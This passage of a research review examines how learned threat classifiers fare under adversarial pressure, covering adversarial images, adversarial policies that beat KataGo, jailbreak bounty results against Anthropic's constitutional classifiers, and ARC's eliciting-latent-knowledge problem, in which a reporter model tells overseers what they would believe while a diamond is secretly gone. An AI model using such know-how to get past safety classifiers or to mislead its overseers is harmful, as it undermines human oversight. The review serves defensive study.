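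For other cost functions, the defender's problem can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues showed that no efficient procedure always comes close to the best classifier unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a similar assumption, no efficient procedure can always find even a classifier that no small change would improve. Both results are about the worst case, so they don't rule out good solutions to particular problems. Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier at detecting spam in reviews from a Brazilian social network when there was only a little gaming, even though the cost function it used was only roughly right.

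A threat filter has an easier task than the school in one respect. The school wants to know how many books a family had before it started buying, but the filter only has to classify the message that arrives. If the spammer has removed the malicious link and left nothing else harmful, "safe" is the correct label.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested whether a rule that anticipates such changes works better with real people. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that imitated those of digital lenders and recorded how people used their phones, such as how many calls they made and texts they sent. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for appearing to have a certain characteristic.

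In the experiment's control weeks, people received the same payment however they used their phones. In other weeks, the app rewarded a single behaviour, for example by paying 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. In the last part of the study, it offered people up to 1,000 shillings if a formula classified them, based on their phone use, as having a high income, being intelligent, or using their phone a lot. The average payment in these weeks was about $3. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw the formula and whether it was standard or designed to withstand gaming.

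In the single-behaviour weeks, the researchers measured how easily people could change each habit. A reward of one US cent per text raised texts sent by about 25 a week. One cent for each different person called during working hours raised that number by only about 0.5. The researchers assumed that changing a habit by an amount d costs cd²/2. If the formula pays b per unit, a person gains bd − cd²/2, which is greatest at d = b/c. The 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* estimates c at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, so the same reward changes texting about 14 times as much as calling.

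The response to the full formulas was less clear. The standard formula for income paid about 0.6 cents for each call made, deducted 0.4 cents for each text sent and added a little for each text received. People who saw it made about 12 more calls a week and sent about 16 fewer texts, both of which increased their payment. People who knew only that they should look like high earners made 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts. None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

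Gaming would do little harm if everyone did it equally, because the defender could subtract the same amount from every score. But someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their habits as someone at the 10th. The robust formula therefore gave less weight to habits that were easy to change. It cut the deduction for each text from about 0.4 cents to 0.1 cents but reduced the payment for calls only slightly.

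On data from the control weeks, the robust formulas were slightly less accurate than the standard ones. When people could see the formulas, the robust ones had 13 percent less error on average ($4.31 against $4.93). In the later version of the paper, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that disclosure reduced the accuracy of standard formulas by 23 percent and that of robust ones by 9.3 percent, with standard errors of about 6 and 4 percentage points.

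This is good evidence that a defender can gain by anticipating the response, but the setting was mild. The stakes were a few dollars, and participants had a week to respond. Three habits explained less than 2 percent of the differences in income, so predictions of income had little accuracy to lose. The participants also had no wish to do harm. A determined fraudster with months to prepare would probably change his habits much more.

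### The chance to respond

An agent can consider millions of plans before anyone sees the one it chooses. An adversary's attempts arrive one after another, so the defender may be able to change the classifier between them. Many companies do this by retraining their classifiers on recent data.

Retraining can fail even if the defender sees everything. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule based on three habits, one of which predicted the outcome best but was also the easiest to change. The first rule relied on that habit and failed when people changed it. The retrained rule gave it almost no weight, so people stopped bothering to change it. That made the habit look reliable in the next round of data, and the third rule was nearly the same as the first. The rule was still alternating after a thousand rounds. Each version fitted the latest data well but had a squared error of more than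 1,000 in use, compared with about 7 for a rule that anticipated how people would respond. Björkegren and colleagues chose this case to show how retraining can fail. In other cases the rule stabilizes, especially if the defender keeps the data from earlier rounds.

A defender must also notice the threats that the classifier misses. Because the classifier has labelled them safe, the defender has to find out about them some other way, such as from customers who complain about spam. If a thief copies a secret file and leaves no trace, the defender has nothing to learn from.

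### Does a defender need the attacker's abilities?

The forum post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* tentatively proposes that defensive AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against, though not necessarily at the same level. The thesis is about defending humanity indefinitely against AI that could destroy it, without crippling humanity's future. If the thesis is right, nobody can build weak AI to defend against strong AI, and a simple threat classifier would not be enough. The post says that the thesis may be too strong.

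The post gives three reasons to think that attack and defense take similar skills. Both sides need the same understanding of the world, just as hackers and security staff both have to understand operating systems. Both have to search for weaknesses. And even a lopsided conflict contains evenly matched contests, such as a firefight between an occupying army and guerrillas, where both sides need to shoot well. The post also gives a reason for doubt. An attacker has to find one weakness, while a defender has to make sure there are none, but the defender may be able to rule out a whole category at once. For example, programmers can prove mathematically that software is free of certain kinds of flaw, which takes different skills from hacking.

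The differences between inside and outside pressure give more grounds for doubt. A defender needs no hacking skill to charge for accounts or to keep its filter on a server where nobody can copy it. The researchers in Kenya didn't need to be good at imitating a high earner's phone habits. They held focus groups to find the most effective tricks, taught them to the participants and measured how much people changed. They also asked 177 people, including economists and online workers, to predict the results. These predictions implied costs that were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. So a defender doesn't need an attacker's abilities if it knows what attackers can do and what it costs them.

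That knowledge is much harder to get if the attacker is more capable than any person. Nobody could hire people to try its methods, and experts would have no basis for predicting what those methods would require. The defender might then need an AI with similar abilities to find out what to defend against. Limits on tries would also help less. The 0.1 percent chance per account holds only if the adversary's first try is no better than a random threat, but an adversary that can build a good model of the classifier and practise on it might succeed on the first try. The thesis is therefore weak as a general rule about classifiers but more plausible for the extreme case it was meant for.

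### When one miss is final

The thesis also depends on whether a defender can survive attacks and learn from them. According to the post, defenders most need to find weaknesses themselves when a single failure would do too much damage. If they can tolerate some failures, attackers do part of the searching for them.

Suppose a classifier starts with a miss rate of 0.1 percent, and the defender notices every miss and makes a repair that halves the rate. The first miss takes 1,000 tries on average, the second another 2,000 and the third another 4,000. The expected number of tries up to the k-th miss is

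(2^k − 1)/p.

For k = 10 this is about a million, so in a million tries the defender suffers about 10 misses instead of 1,000. This estimate is optimistic, because an adversary may switch to the next unblocked option. But for spam or small frauds, even a much slower improvement could be enough.

If the first miss is a catastrophe that nobody can undo, the repairs come too late. A first miss is almost certain within a million tries, and the 990 misses that the repairs would have prevented no longer matter. To keep the risk of any miss below 1 percent, the miss rate must be about one in 100,000 for 1,000 tries and about one in 100 million for a million tries. These totals include every adversary's tries, so limiting each user's tries helps only if there are few users. A thousand people with one try each have the same 63 percent chance of getting something through as one person with a thousand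 tries.

Such low miss rates are also hard to confirm. If a classifier catches all n test attacks, the defender can be 95 percent confident only that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate of one in 100 million would take about 300 million test attacks without a miss, and the result would hold only if real attackers chose their inputs the same way the testers did.

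## What has happened when learned concepts faced adversaries?

Nobody can run enough tests to confirm a miss rate of one in 100 million, but researchers can search for misses and report how hard they are to find. They have done this with image classifiers, programs that play the board game Go, and the classifiers that guard language models. They usually had complete copies of the image classifiers, could query the Go programs' networks but not read their inner workings, and could only send messages to the guarded language models.

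### Small changes to images

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photo of a cat that a leading image classifier labels correctly with 88 percent confidence. He then shows an altered copy that looks the same to people, but the classifier labels it guacamole with 99 percent confidence. Carlini says this error is harmless in itself but matters because it points to a weakness in all machine learning models.

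RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records how well defenses against such changes work. One of its tables uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. A network gets credit for an attacked image only if a set of strong automatic searches finds no altered version that the network labels wrongly. The searches may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

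A network with no defense gets 94.78 percent of ordinary images right and none of the attacked ones. The best defended networks have improved as follows:

| Year | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2021 record still stood at the end of 2022, and in April 2026 the table had no entry dated after 2024. The best network, trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, gets about 26 percent of attacked images wrong, four times its error rate on ordinary ones. On a collection with 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench gets 75.22 percent of ordinary images right, but 42.66 percent of attacked ones.

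For ImageNet, a collection of larger photos, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives figures from around 2022. The most accurate network got 91 percent of ordinary images right. One defended system got 74 percent right without an attack and 43 percent under an attack that could change each colour value by at most 4. Another defended system, which came with a mathematical guarantee, got 84 percent of ordinary images right, a level undefended networks had reached four years earlier. FAR.AI calls such losses in accuracy a "robustness tax". The guarantee covered 77.8 percent of images for changes up to a certain size, but 54.6 percent for changes three times as large, which is less than the 62 percent of ordinary images that an early network got right in 2012.

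Accuracies measured by attack are upper limits, because a stronger attack may find errors that the standard ones missed. One defense on the CIFAR-10 table scored 75.28 percent against the standard attacks, which would have put it in first place, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10 percent. Another fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent. Carlini gives a worse example from a leading security conference. The defended classifier got 92 percent of ordinary images right, but when he ran its authors' own attack on a sample of images, the accuracy rose to 100 percent, which meant the attack had to be faulty. Carlini changed one character of the code, and the accuracy fell to 5 percent.

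He estimates that researchers have written over 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years. In 2020, accuracy under attack seemed on track to reach about 90 percent within a few years, but progress then slowed. The table shows the slowdown he describes, with the best result rising by 22 percentage points from 2018 to 2020 and by 8 in the following four years.

Carlini thinks researchers may have set themselves too hard a problem, since they assume the attacker knows the whole network and can alter any pixel. But the test is also too easy in one way, because it limits attackers to small changes, and real attackers have no such limit. In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no effective defense against unrestricted changes outside toy settings.

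### The images a network accepts

The searches on RobustBench start from a real photo and look for a similar image that the network misclassifies. An agent told to produce a cat would instead look for whatever scores highest on its concept of a cat. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ran a search much like the agent's, adjusting random noise until a network was more than 90 percent confident that it showed a cat. With ordinary networks, the results still look like noise to a person.

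To find out how varied these accepted images were, they used a measure called the participation ratio. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of a set of images along each of its principal directions, which are perpendicular to one another. The ratio is

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

The ratio equals 1 if the images differ in only one direction, and equals the number of dimensions if they differ equally in every direction. In CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 dimensions, real photos of a single class had a ratio of about 10, while the images that an undefended network accepted as members of a class had a ratio of about 3,060. For full-sized images, which have 150,528 dimensions, the ratio was about 20 for real photos and more than 130,000 for the accepted images. CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, accepted as wide a variety of images for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

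Part of this variety probably comes from the method. Each search began at a different random image and stopped as soon as the network was confident, so the results must have kept much of their original noise. But this also means the network would accept an image close to almost any noise.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks that varied in accuracy under attack. The networks that accepted a narrower range of images withstood attacks better, and an image had to be changed more before they wrongly accepted it. Even the most robust networks accepted a far wider range than people would. The accepted images began to look right to people only in the few classes where the range came close to that of real photos.

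This experiment comes closest to testing inside and outside pressure on the same concept. It suggests that failures under the two pressures have a common cause, since a concept that accepts a lot of nonsense also has errors close to real photos. But a correlation across 18 networks doesn't establish that narrowing a concept makes it robust, because training on attacked images may do both. The experiment also included no agent with a goal, so it doesn't show how much harm each kind of search would do.

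### A Go program that misjudged its own position

Go programs, unlike image classifiers, are goal-directed agents. KataGo, the strongest one available to the public, has a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, KataGo looks ahead through many possible continuations and uses these estimates to choose among them. It learned its concept of a winning position through self-play, which means learning from the results of games against itself.

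Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's internal values, and it could only make legal moves.

The first adversary was trained in 20 GPU days (days of work by one graphics processor), 0.13 percent of the GPU time used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead but played about as well as a top-100 European player. The adversary exploited a flaw in how KataGo decides when to end a game. After the researchers added a hand-written rule to prevent this, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

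A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. Its training took about 2,223 GPU days, or about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, which was examining enough positions per move to be much stronger than the best human players. Examining more positions helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

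The adversary won by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones, which KataGo did not recognize as vulnerable. KataGo often put its chance of winning above 99 percent until one move before the capture. The adversary is otherwise a weak player that human amateurs can beat. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also beat KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

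Two other superhuman programs had the same weakness. Without training against them, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an amateur would expect to win none.

### Repairing the Go program

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which this kind of capture was under way. The adversary's results got steadily worse, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games against the latest version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days against the new versions. It won 47 percent of 400 games, still by capturing a ring of stones but in a slightly different way.

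In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses more systematically. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs are far better than people on average, an attacker has only a limited number of legal moves, and a defender can become harder to exploit without giving up playing strength. People also find the weakness easy to understand and can quickly teach a novice to avoid it.

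One defense came from KataGo's developers, who trained it for another year on the known positions. A new adversary, trained with 6 percent of the computing power used for KataGo, won 91 percent of its games against this version by exploiting a weakness unrelated to rings of stones. It won less often when KataGo looked further ahead. Another adversary used rings again and won 65 percent of its games against a stronger setting. The developers added examples of both attacks to the training, but a third adversary won 56 percent of its games against the resulting version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

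For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42 percent even when KataGo looked far ahead. That adversary had trained with 26 percent of the computing power used for the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary outside the nine rounds, using less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power. It won 81 percent of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when KataGo examined 4,096.

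The third defense used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network combines information from small patches of the board, and its developer had suspected that this made it misjudge large groups of stones. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at the level of the best humans but lost 78 percent of its games against an adversary trained to capture rings of stones.

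These repairs worked well against any fixed attack and poorly against new ones. The successful attacks differ in ways that seem minor to people, who defend against all of them in the same way. KataGo apparently learned to recognize the examples it had seen without learning what they had in common. This is the problem of the nearest unblocked option, in a setting where the forbidden outcome is easy to define.

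The defenses did make attacks harder, particularly when the defended program looked many moves ahead. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still succeed. The main obstacle was producing enough attacks, because training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting a program keep learning while an adversary trains against it. All the adversaries had a fixed opponent, so they could play as many practice games as their computing power allowed, with no penalty for losing.

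### What self-play had and had not corrected

KataGo's evaluation was under inside pressure throughout training. In every game, both sides searched for moves that led to highly rated positions, and the final score showed whether the ratings were right. If KataGo overrated a kind of position that its opponent knew how to attack, it lost games, and training lowered the rating. A language model that optimizes a learned reward model gets no such correction, which helps explain why the answers in the over-optimization experiments eventually got worse.

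Self-play removed the errors that a copy of KataGo could exploit, which was enough to make KataGo superhuman, but it did not remove errors that both sides shared. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe, so does the copy it is playing against, and the copy is unlikely to try to capture the ring. The mistake therefore doesn't show up in the final scores.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Tseng and colleagues call self-play a likely remaining cause because their transformer had the same weakness, but they don't rule out that a much deeper network would avoid it. They suggest that a program that plays only copies of itself may stop exploring. Training against varied opponents might help, but they did not test this.

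Ordinary use did not expose the error either. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their attacks.

The Go results complicate premise 1, that an agent's search finds the errors in its own concept. KataGo's search found many, and this improved its concept because the right answer could be determined afterwards from the rules of the game. The errors that remained were ones its search tended not to reach. An outside adversary can therefore find flaws that the agent's own search has missed for years. A threat classifier has even less chance to correct its errors, since its misses often go unnoticed.

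### Classifiers that guard language models

Companies that provide language models try to prevent them from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request that gets past these safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the threat classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop jailbreaks. It focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Someone without expertise would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of little use.

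The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of each kind, which are then translated, reworded and disguised to make the training set more varied. Two classifiers are trained on this set. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the protected model's answer as it appears and can cut it off.

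To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten dangerous questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage records that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on this, and very probably more than 3,000. Nobody got answers to all ten questions past the classifiers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unguarded model, nobody got more than six answers. One report at first seemed to show complete success, but a programming error had let some text through after the classifier flagged it.

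The prototype also refused many more harmless requests than later versions. For regular use, Anthropic trained new classifiers and ran automated tests on them with jailbreak attempts that were not in the training data. The guarded model refused over 95 percent of these attempts, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 percent more compute. The long contest with human attackers tested the prototype, so it does not show how well the new classifiers would have resisted them.

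The 95 percent figure is also hard to convert into an estimate of risk. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 40 percent chance of getting at least one answer in ten tries. But an attacker needs more than one answer, and the attempts may not be independent, since a method that works on one question may work on the next.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system with the original design against further attacks and developed three replacements. The first is a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question. The second uses a small classifier to screen every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones, about 10 percent of the total, to a more accurate classifier. The final system does its first screening with a probe, a simple formula applied to the language model's internal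 activity, which takes almost no computation.

Testers now had eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
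|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the original design got it to answer all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding one. One attack on the single classifier also got answers to all eight, but it took 100 hours to find. The bounty program produced no such attack on the last two systems. Expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

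Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe these as the strongest results of the four, but testers found too few vulnerabilities to show that the final system is more secure than its predecessor. If the two were equally vulnerable, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have about a 48 percent chance of finding no more than one. If the final system were as vulnerable as the original design, that chance would still be about 12 percent. The evidence for the reduction in cost is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the gain in security.

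The final system would have refused only one request in 2,000 during a month of real traffic, and some of those requests may have been dangerous. The classifiers ran in the background during this trial and did not block anyone. A defender could make them stricter, but with millions of users, even a small increase in the refusal rate would affect many people.

As with spam, the changes that get an attack past a classifier can make the result less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues asked a model difficult science questions in the formats that two successful kinds of attack require. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. But the large difference between the two suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

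Combining classifiers helped partly because they made different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. An attacker therefore has more trouble finding an input that both the probe and the separate classifier will miss. However, this test used a fixed set of old attacks, and the Go programs also did well against old attacks.

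All these results come from the developer's own reports and measure what paid testers found in limited time. Carlini thinks nobody yet knows how to evaluate such defenses properly. He can tell within two days whether a defense for an image classifier works, because an automatic search will find its errors. Text offers an attacker fewer possibilities than images do, so language models may be easier to defend. But text also makes that kind of search much harder, so a developer could have a sound defense and be unable to prove it.

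### How much effort each concept withstood

Automatic searches defeat an undefended image classifier on every test image with almost no effort. The best defended classifier still gives the right answer on 74 percent of images under attack. An adversary needed about 2,200 GPU days of training to beat KataGo in nearly every game, and adversaries that used between 5 and 26 percent as much computing power as the defender beat the repaired versions. A skilled person broke Anthropic's original design with about 27 hours of work, while its latest design had one serious failure and no complete one in 1,736 hours of testing.

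The attackers who had the most access needed the least effort, which fits the earlier argument that access to a concept makes its errors easier to find. But the comparison is rough because success meant something different in each case. An attack on an image classifier needed only one wrong label, while a Go adversary had to win a whole game and a jailbreak had to produce detailed answers to eight questions. Anthropic's testers might also have succeeded much sooner with a private copy of the classifiers to practise on.

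Good performance on ordinary inputs was a poor predictor of performance under attack, which is the important result for premise 3. The undefended image classifier was slightly more accurate on ordinary photos than the best defended one, and KataGo was superhuman in ordinary play. The results for the guarded language models support the premise best, because attackers had to work through a service someone else controlled and obtain a great deal before they could do harm.

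None of these experiments applies inside and outside pressure to the same concept and compares the damage. KataGo's evaluation was under both kinds of pressure, but the rules of Go corrected what its own search got wrong, and nobody compared the two. Salvatore and colleagues searched the same networks in both ways, but without giving any agent a goal. A direct test would take one learned score for harmfulness, let a planner choose the best plan that passes it, and let an adversary with the same access and number of tries look for the most harmful plan that passes. Until someone runs that test, only the mathematics supports the claim that the two pressures are equal under equal conditions.

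## Would a classifier that nobody attacks still need to know what a threat is?

Every failure in the experiments above came from someone searching for errors. According to Premise 4, a threat classifier avoids the ontology identification problem because it does not itself search for errors. If so, a classifier that nobody attacks should not have the problem. New kinds of danger are a good test of this, because they can arise without anyone searching for them.

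### A poison that works in a new way

Suppose a food safety agency trains a filter on 5,000 substances that chemists have labelled poisonous or harmless. Every poison among them stops the heart, blocks breathing or destroys the liver within a week. A company then invents a sweetener that does none of these things but builds up in the brain and causes dementia after ten years. The company doesn't know this and didn't design the sweetener to get past the filter, but the filter still labels it safe.

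At least two rules fit all 5,000 labels. One defines a poison as anything that quickly attacks the heart, lungs or liver, and the other as anything that makes people seriously ill. The two rules classify the sweetener differently, and the labels are no evidence for one over the other. The earlier guarantee for a changing source of inputs doesn't apply here, because it covers only inputs that become at most k times as likely as before. The sweetener didn't exist when the agency collected its examples, so its probability was zero and no k is large enough.

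Premise 4 runs together two ways for a concept to fail:

- Exploitation at the edge: people have a definite answer, the learned concept gets it wrong, and a search finds the case. How often this happens depends on search pressure.
- No settled application: nothing the system has learned determines how the concept applies to the new case. How often this happens depends on how often the world produces something new.

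An adversary could look for unsettled cases, but the sweetener reached the filter without an adversary. Premise 3 requires the concept to be right on the inputs the classifier receives, and these can include new dangers. The step to premise 4 therefore works only where new kinds of danger are rare, as with the turbine bearings.

The sweetener is an unsettled case only for the filter, since a doctor who learned that it causes dementia would call it a poison. Suppose another substance damages no organ and shortens no life, but leaves people permanently content and uninterested in their former ambitions. Doctors might disagree about whether it is a poison, and learning more about its chemistry wouldn't settle the question.

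### Does "threat" depend on "harm"?

A threat is something likely to cause harm. If harm means the loss of anything people value, a threat classifier has to capture the same values as a goal specification. Classifying threats would then be no easier than specifying goals, at least in this respect.

One reply is that harm to health or property covers much less than everything people value. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes a similar argument. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. The systems also wouldn't need correct answers in borderline cases, because if it is unclear whether people are still alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. A classifier could therefore treat the contentment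 drug as a threat without deciding whether that kind of contentment is good.

People may not even need a correct theory of the harm. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows about viruses and a person who believes that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should tell this person that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that the person calls miasma. If a terrorist found the guest list and poisoned all ten, the AI should say that miasma was not present. They admit that the boundaries here are fuzzy, but the example suggests that a filter could classify the sweetener correctly if its concept of poison referred to whatever makes people ill, even if nobody had foreseen how the sweetener does so.

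Labels also contain less information than a full set of preferences. Labelling 1,000 outcomes "threat" or "safe" takes 1,000 bits. Ranking them from best to worst takes log₂(1000!), or about 8,500 bits.

The other side of the argument is that new cases bring the remaining values back in. A cancer drug poisons healthy cells, and whether a filter should block it depends on what patients gain. Let p be the probability that an input is a threat, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Blocking the input is the better choice if pM > (1 − p)F, which means

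p > F/(M + F).

If the harm from a miss (M) is 999 times the harm from a false alarm (F), the filter should block anything with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a threat. Even if M includes only damage to health, F includes whatever people lose when the filter blocks something useful. If it blocks a medicine, they might lose the chance to work, travel or see their children grow up.

A narrow concept of harm can also miss slow changes to people themselves. Christiano and colleagues discuss tiny machines in a man's brain. If the machines affect which number he picks when asked for a random one, the report doesn't require an AI to mention them, because people ordinarily explain such a choice as chance. If they make him say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, saying that he answered from what he learned at school would be plainly false. Whether machines that influence only random-looking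 choices are harmful depends on how much people value making those choices themselves. The report acknowledges the broader worry that people's development could go wrong in a vast number of ways without anything looking wrong, but treats it as a separate problem.

The first side is right that a poison filter has to account for far fewer values than an AI that runs a hospital. But the filter still has to account for the values that matter for classifying each new substance, and its designers can't know in advance which those will be.

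### A diamond that only looks safe

Even a question that involves no difficult values can be hard to ask. The ARC report's main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI contains a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos they would like.

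Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. A sequence might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict the video, the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow. ARC wants to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the reporter to report what the predictor represents.

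The reporter takes no action, so when it labels plans as safe or unsafe for the diamond, it is a threat classifier. Its trainers can use only cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter fit all of those cases. A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model of the world and reports where it is. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. A table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows that both say the diamond is there when it is. When the diamond is gone but still appears in the video, the translator says it is gone and the simulator says it is there. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces them.

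In the SmartVault, the AI searches for plans with good-looking videos, but the two reporters would also differ without this search. Suppose lightning freezes the camera's picture and a flood then carries the diamond away. A person would still see a diamond on the screen, so the simulator would answer "yes". Such accidents are rare, but a search for good-looking videos could make misleading videos common.

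The translator has to connect two ontologies, the person's and the predictor's. A person may think of the diamond as being "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", while the predictor may record what is at every point in space. This translation is easy, because the translator can check the points until it finds the diamond. Others could be much harder. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, calls learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues think an AI is unlikely to describe everything in terms of some unfamiliar physics. They are more worried about messy differences, like those in today's language models, where researchers can recognize some of the internal structure but not most of it.

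ARC has considered several ways to make training favour the translator. One is to prefer simpler reporters, since a simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a translator needs only a definition of each concept. But the translator's complexity can grow with the size of the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on the person's model, so the simulator may be simpler if the predictor is large enough. Another is to reward varied answers, because the translator distinguishes situations that look the same to people, but a reporter could earn this reward by answering partly at random.

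These are thought experiments, and ARC rejects a training method if it can describe one plausible case, even an unlikely one, in which the method fails. They show that ARC had found no method it could rely on in the worst case, not that ordinary training usually produces a simulator. Christiano and colleagues were very unsure whether matching the two ontologies was 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining problem. A later, more informal ARC post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, still starts from the difference between a diamond that stays in the vault and one that only appears to.

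### Can easy answers settle every case?

Flint, Shimi and Miles, whose post on automated ontology identification came up earlier, asked what would follow if someone solved this problem. Their argument applies to any yes-or-no question, and for a threat classifier the question is "Is this input safe?"

Let E₀ be a set of inputs that people can label without error. Suppose an algorithm takes a finite number of labelled examples from E₀, together with a predictor that has already done most of the necessary work, and returns a classifier with two guarantees:

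- Safety: the classifier never labels a threat "safe". It may give false alarms.
- Generalization: it labels at least one input outside E₀ "safe".

Each guarantee is easy to meet on its own. A classifier that memorizes its examples and blocks everything else never misses a threat, and one that guesses at random will pass some inputs outside E₀.

Together they allow the algorithm to build on its own results. Let B₁ be the inputs outside E₀ that the classifier labels "safe". By the safety guarantee, all of them really are safe, so they can join the set of inputs with known labels:

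E₁ = E₀ ∪ B₁.

The algorithm can now run again on examples from E₁ to produce a larger set E₂, and so on. If a suitable predictor is always available, the process reaches a fixed point, where another round would change nothing, only when the set contains every safe input. Everything outside the set is then a threat, and the classifier is right about every input.

The three found this result hard to believe because it meant that a finite number of easy, factual answers would fix the right label for every possible input, including inputs that nobody understands and inputs that would make people change their concepts. In Flint's example, the organizers of a paragliding event had to distinguish licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the right licence. The organizers could have extended their categories in several sensible ways, and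 they chose one that suited their aims. An algorithm could have reliably made the same choice only if it had information about those aims, but the examples it learned from contained only facts about pilots.

An algorithm might instead stop before it reaches such cases. The three replied that it would have to recognize when a concept no longer serves people's purposes, which also requires knowing those purposes. They concluded that no algorithm could meet both guarantees from a limited set of easy cases, but did not find a proof.

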